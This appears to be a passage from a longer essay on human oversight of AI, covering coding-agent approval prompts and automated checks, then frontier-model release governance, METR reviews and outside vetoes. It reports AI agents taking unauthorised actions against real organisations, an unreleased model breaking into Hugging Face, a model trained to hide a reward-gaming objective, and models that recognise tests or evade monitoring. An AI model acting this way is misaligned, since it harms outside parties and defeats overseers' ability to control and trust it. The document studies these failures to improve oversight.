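Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, edits two files and proposes a command that would download a package from the internet. Before the command runs, the program that hosts the agent checks it against a set of rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands that stay within those limits, but it must wait for permission to do anything else.

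The programmer sees the proposed command and can reject it or approve it once. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the programmer can also approve that type of action for the rest of the session. After an approval, the command runs and the agent uses the result to choose its next step, which may also need approval.

When an agent asks for approval, the prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the programmer's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let every action run without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Since these are all reports of damage, they don't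 show how often prompts prevent it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands without reading them, but a high approval rate can't establish this, because most commands are harmless. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 needed permission, and a second AI reviewed those and denied only seven. If that AI was roughly right, a careful person would have approved 99% of the requests. Claude Code users who approve 97% of requests may be rejecting some commands needlessly, although the two products ask permission for different things.

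Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than a mistake in the plan, but users who reject plans this often are presumably reading them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that agents are no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

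Experienced users also turn off the prompts more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to monitoring the work.

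Users do interrupt agents, but most often to supply missing information or a correction, and next most often because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). In that survey, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who watches for wasted effort may also notice danger, but the interruption rate doesn't show that they do.

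### One dangerous command

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

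Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace the prompts with the automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, so they had little reason to fear for their files. People working on their own projects might check commands more carefully. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

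The published results do not include the number of safe commands the testers refused. That number matters less here than it does for bail, where needless overrides can outweigh the errors a judge corrects. Refusing a safe command usually delays the programmer by a few seconds.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each one. They blocked 60% of those that overreached and allowed 94% of those that the task required.

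There were only 18 of these prompts, and each described an action in plain language. Unwanted actions were also common, which makes them easier to spot than a single dangerous command among dozens of safe ones. It is also debatable whether all the unwanted actions were errors. For example, most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate.

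Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action individually. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less careful.

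### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands in a session, and four are dangerous, one among the first 50 and three later. If the software asks about all 200, a person who performs like the testers will catch 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 dangerous commands on average. If it asks about only 20, including three of the dangerous ones, the person should stay at the early rate and catch 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. The person catches more with a tenth as many prompts, even though one dangerous command runs without a prompt. But on average more than three of the four dangerous commands still run, so asking less often isn't enough.

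Developers have responded by letting software do most of the approving. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read files without asking. It may also edit files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as most commands and anything outside the project. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, would have interrupted the user three times instead of 720 in the sample of 10,000 actions.

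The automated checks make mistakes too. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them, about nine. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

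Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted command, because users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so the advice serves its interests, but the evidence supports it. The EU's AI Act does not require approval of every action either. Governments could reasonably require independent testing of the automated checks, because nearly all the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the checks or from evaluations those companies commissioned.

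### Reading the finished code

Programmers can also let the agent finish and then review its work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they mostly did this and rarely watched an agent while it worked. The developers found its code harder to review than their own, and had to reread it after every correction in case something else had changed. To save time, they often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some were much stricter with code that belonged to a larger system, and one approved every line.

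*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) acknowledges that the amount of code AI agents produce quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. In Wu's survey, 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace.

Public records suggest that how often people review coding agents' changes varies a lot by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 5.4% of the changes proposed by Codex and 51.2% of those proposed by GitHub's Copilot, though someone may have read a change without leaving a record. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran an automatic scanner on 675 proposed security changes. Among those from Cursor, another agent, the scanner found possible flaws in 11.1% of the changes people had accepted and 20% of those they had rejected. Reviewers may have filtered out some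 bad code, but they also accepted some changes with possible flaws.

Careful code review also doesn't protect against harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

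### Agents and risk scores

A programmer with hundreds of approval prompts has much the same problem as an official with 400 files, but the programmer's is worse in one respect because reviewing is the official's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe while also pursuing their own goal. Automation bias can affect both the official and the programmer, and both often depend on the system's own account of the case. Unlike a risk score, an agent can also misdescribe what it has done.

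Programmers have some advantages over officials, however. They can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a judge can't test a decision to jail someone. Programmers can also undo many mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million, and the estimate relies on Claude to classify them.

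A programmer who approves a bad command may lose their own work, so they have more reason to be careful than an official whose mistake would harm a claimant instead. But high stakes don't reliably make people careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. So did developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

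These advantages would mostly disappear if a welfare office used an agent to prepare benefit decisions. The official could not run a test to see whether a claimant was ill, and the claimant would suffer from any mistake.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access and with some of the models' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a publicly used open-source project and tried to get it approved. A human maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

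The maintainer was in a better position than someone clicking through prompts. The change came from outside, so none of the maintainer's own work depended on it, and the project would stay the same until somebody approved it. Maintainers also tend to know their code well. One refusal can't show how often other maintainers would catch such a change, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

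Nobody at AISI had been approving the agents' actions one by one. Staff found out when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and they shut down every run within about an hour. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

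## Does human sign-off show that a frontier AI model is safe to release?

AISI's staff stopped their misbehaving agents within about an hour, but a company can't undo a model's release so easily once criminals have used the model or it has helped to build its successor. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of the day, worry that one might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A model might also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Before release, someone at the company has to decide that these risks are acceptable.

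### Who approves a model

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a risk report every three to six months on what the company's models can do, how they behaved in tests and what protections are in place. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with planned training and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

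At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a major release, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

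The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to decide before general release whether the safety case for a dangerous capability was adequate. The company updated the framework in April 2026.

Policies like these commonly promise both internal and external oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But at all three companies, the people who give final approval work for the company. California and the EU require companies to document how they manage severe risks, but neither requires government approval before release.

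A company may also approve a model without considering it safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, its firmest commitments to delay have depended on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Anthropic's leaders could therefore approve a model while publicly describing its risks as high, if they thought that stopping would not make the world safer.

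### What METR could not rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a four-part case against catastrophic misalignment. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not very good at acting in secret, and that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers it very unlikely that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and it expects safeguards to stop most of what remains. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may hide better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognises tests could misbehave only when it isn't being tested.

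In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk from such misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

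These judgements are consistent. A bank is fairly safe from a thief who can't open the vault, even if nobody knows whether the alarm works. But Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, so it may not be able to cite limited capability as a reason to approve the next one.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

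METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Even with this access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

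Outsiders can't easily check who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, a legitimate concern if the aim is to avoid a race. METR could still disclose where redactions mattered to its conclusions. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

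Anthropic (2026) had already written in February 2026 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy requires a full external review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report is heavily redacted, but Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed that threshold.

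### Better access and better judgement

Inspectors can find hidden misalignment in some conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to give answers that grading software would score highly, even when this made the answers worse, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth failed to find it, and could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

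The experiment was small, the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and the teams knew they were looking for something. But it suggests that an approver who reads a report written by the model's developer, as METR's reviewers did in October, is poorly placed to find what the developer missed.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI has warned that capability claims are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them", meaning that the results depend partly on whether testers give the model suitable tools and enough attempts.

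Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that a human would match the experts' labels 77% of the time; the best AI model did so 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, newer models scored near or below chance.

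With only 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. The human figure measures agreement with other experts, who could all be wrong. Choosing between research proposals also differs from approving a release, where reviewers have test results to examine. Still, if specialists disagree with the expert view on nearly a quarter of proposals, a company should hesitate to rely on one person's reading of a safety argument. It could ask several reviewers to record their verdicts before discussing them, and show the chief executive where they disagreed.

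### Saying no, and finding out afterwards

A chief executive has more freedom to refuse than a Polish job centre clerk, and sometimes does refuse. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also paused its largest training run, and other training for about two weeks. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

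The pause is good evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. But OpenAI wrote the standard that Astra had to meet and also decided whether Astra met it.

Staff below the chief executive have less freedom. The members of the Safety Advisory Group depend on the leadership for reappointment, and under the framework their recommendations should be as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A month's delay visibly hurts the company, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside it. The benefits official who confirms a false accusation faces a similar imbalance.

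OpenAI's other problem that summer shows how an error can occur before anyone asks for approval. During an internal security test, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told it to target the site, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company's new monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore decided how closely to watch the model based on a mistaken estimate that the monitoring might have corrected.

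OpenAI did learn from this. It now requires the monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which takes about 20% more computing. But a break-in at another company is hard to miss. If a model has a hidden flaw that does no visible damage for two years, the person who approved it will appear to have been right during that time.

A long record of approvals without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If each approval carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company could approve 100 models and still have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need about 300 approvals without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the risk per approval was below 1%. Newer models also differ from older ones, so earlier approvals may not be a good guide to their risk.

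Anthropic commits to revisiting some decisions about internal use to check whether they still seem reasonable. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but this review doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

### Is this like reviewing benefit claims?

Much of the evidence against human review concerns reviewers with too many cases and too little time, such as an official clearing 400 files in a day or a programmer clicking through prompts. A frontier company, by contrast, makes a few major release decisions a year. Its executives can take weeks, ask specialists for more tests and release a model to a small group first. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can object.

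Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals also weigh differently here than in benefits decisions. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous flaw. If a needless refusal were as bad as a mistaken approval, a reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to refuse a flawed model as a sound one for the refusals to do more good than harm. But if releasing a flawed model is 1,000 times as bad as delaying a sound one, even refusing at random would do more good than harm, provided that each refusal of a flawed model led someone to find and fix the flaw. Otherwise, the delay would only postpone the harm. With that proviso, an executive can wrongly refuse many sound models and still do more good than harm, which a benefits office could not do with sound claims.

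In other ways the executive's task is harder. A benefits agency can audit 400 random decisions to learn how often its reviewers are wrong, but a company with ten releases has too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Claimants know their own circumstances and can appeal against a bad decision, whereas a misaligned model may hide evidence of its flaws, and the people it eventually harms will have had no part in the process. Executives have time, but their information comes mostly from staff who built the model and want to release it.

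Companies could test human sign-off the way airports test baggage screeners, by planting a known threat. A separate team would train a model to misbehave secretly, and the usual staff would evaluate it and write a risk report without being told. If the executives approved the model for release, the company would learn that its review process can miss a flawed model, which a record with no known failures could not show. The test would cover only flaws the team knew how to create, but companies could run it more often than they release major models.

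### Should outsiders have a veto?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that one such evaluator, METR, is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

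METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not stopped it from reaching unwelcome conclusions. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and computing credits. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. METR could say that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, but it could not make Anthropic withdraw the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

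OpenAI has since started its own pilot with four outside groups, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These rules may give the groups some protection, but the company still sets the terms.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

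Outside testing would help most if it came before the decision. Under Anthropic's current procedure, external reviewers can receive the risk report after the chief executive has approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Evaluators inside the company could see the evidence earlier and notice what a report leaves out. The 90-day waiting period would give them time to examine that evidence, although it may not be long enough to find a flaw that nobody knows how to look for.

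Only the power to block training would let someone outside the company say no. Green's institutional oversight is similar, since it would make an agency justify its plans to a body it does not control. But officials with a veto would need staff who can test models themselves. An official who saw only the company's own report would add little beyond another signature, and the public would probably find that signature more reassuring than a chief executive's.

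David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge that a leading company wants rules that suit it and burden its competitors is plausible. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot, and a government that blocks training could stop challengers from catching up with companies that already have powerful models. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a related reason for suspicion in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saying that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

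A rule that favours Anthropic in some ways could still make its models safer. A waiting period and a power to block training would restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, and a law could exempt smaller developers whose models fall below a capability threshold. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is a good reason to keep it from choosing its evaluators or writing the details, but does little to justify leaving the decision entirely to the company, which has at least as much commercial interest in the result.

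### Keeping people in charge, with AI to help

Some plans for advanced AI would keep people in charge of important decisions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The people in charge would still need AI's help, because they can't review everything that thousands of agents do.

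AI can already help with parts of the job. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. A person who has to approve a model could use similar software to search its logs for suspicious behaviour, then examine the results. *TASTE* gives less reason to ask an AI for the verdict. The August risk report includes a review in which Claude, one of Anthropic's own models, examines the risk assessment. This review may be useful for spotting gaps in the argument, but it can hardly count as independent evidence about Claude.

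The danger is that approval becomes quasi-automated in Wagner's sense. AI systems could run the tests, monitor the model and draft the report, and an executive could read the report carefully and sign it with no other source of information. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in its policy, which warns that once AI does much of the analysis, assessors must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the highest level of loss-of-control risk describes a model that tries to evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. A person's approval of such a model, if based on that monitoring, would provide very little evidence that the model was safe.

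This does not justify letting an AI approve releases alone. An agency can test fraud software on thousands of old cases with known answers before deferring to it, but nobody has thousands of past releases, safe and unsafe, to test an AI approver on. A person can at least refuse to approve a model when evidence is missing, and a court or legislature can demand an explanation from that person.

Keeping people in charge is therefore most useful if they refuse releases by default. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. A company could apply the same caution to release decisions by requiring staff who favor release to show that the model is safe, using evidence it could not have tampered with. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic could have met that standard in July mainly by pointing to what its models could not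 yet do. As models improve, a strict approver would have to refuse more often or get much better evidence. A company that did so alone might fall behind less careful rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not committing unilaterally to its own industry-wide recommendations.
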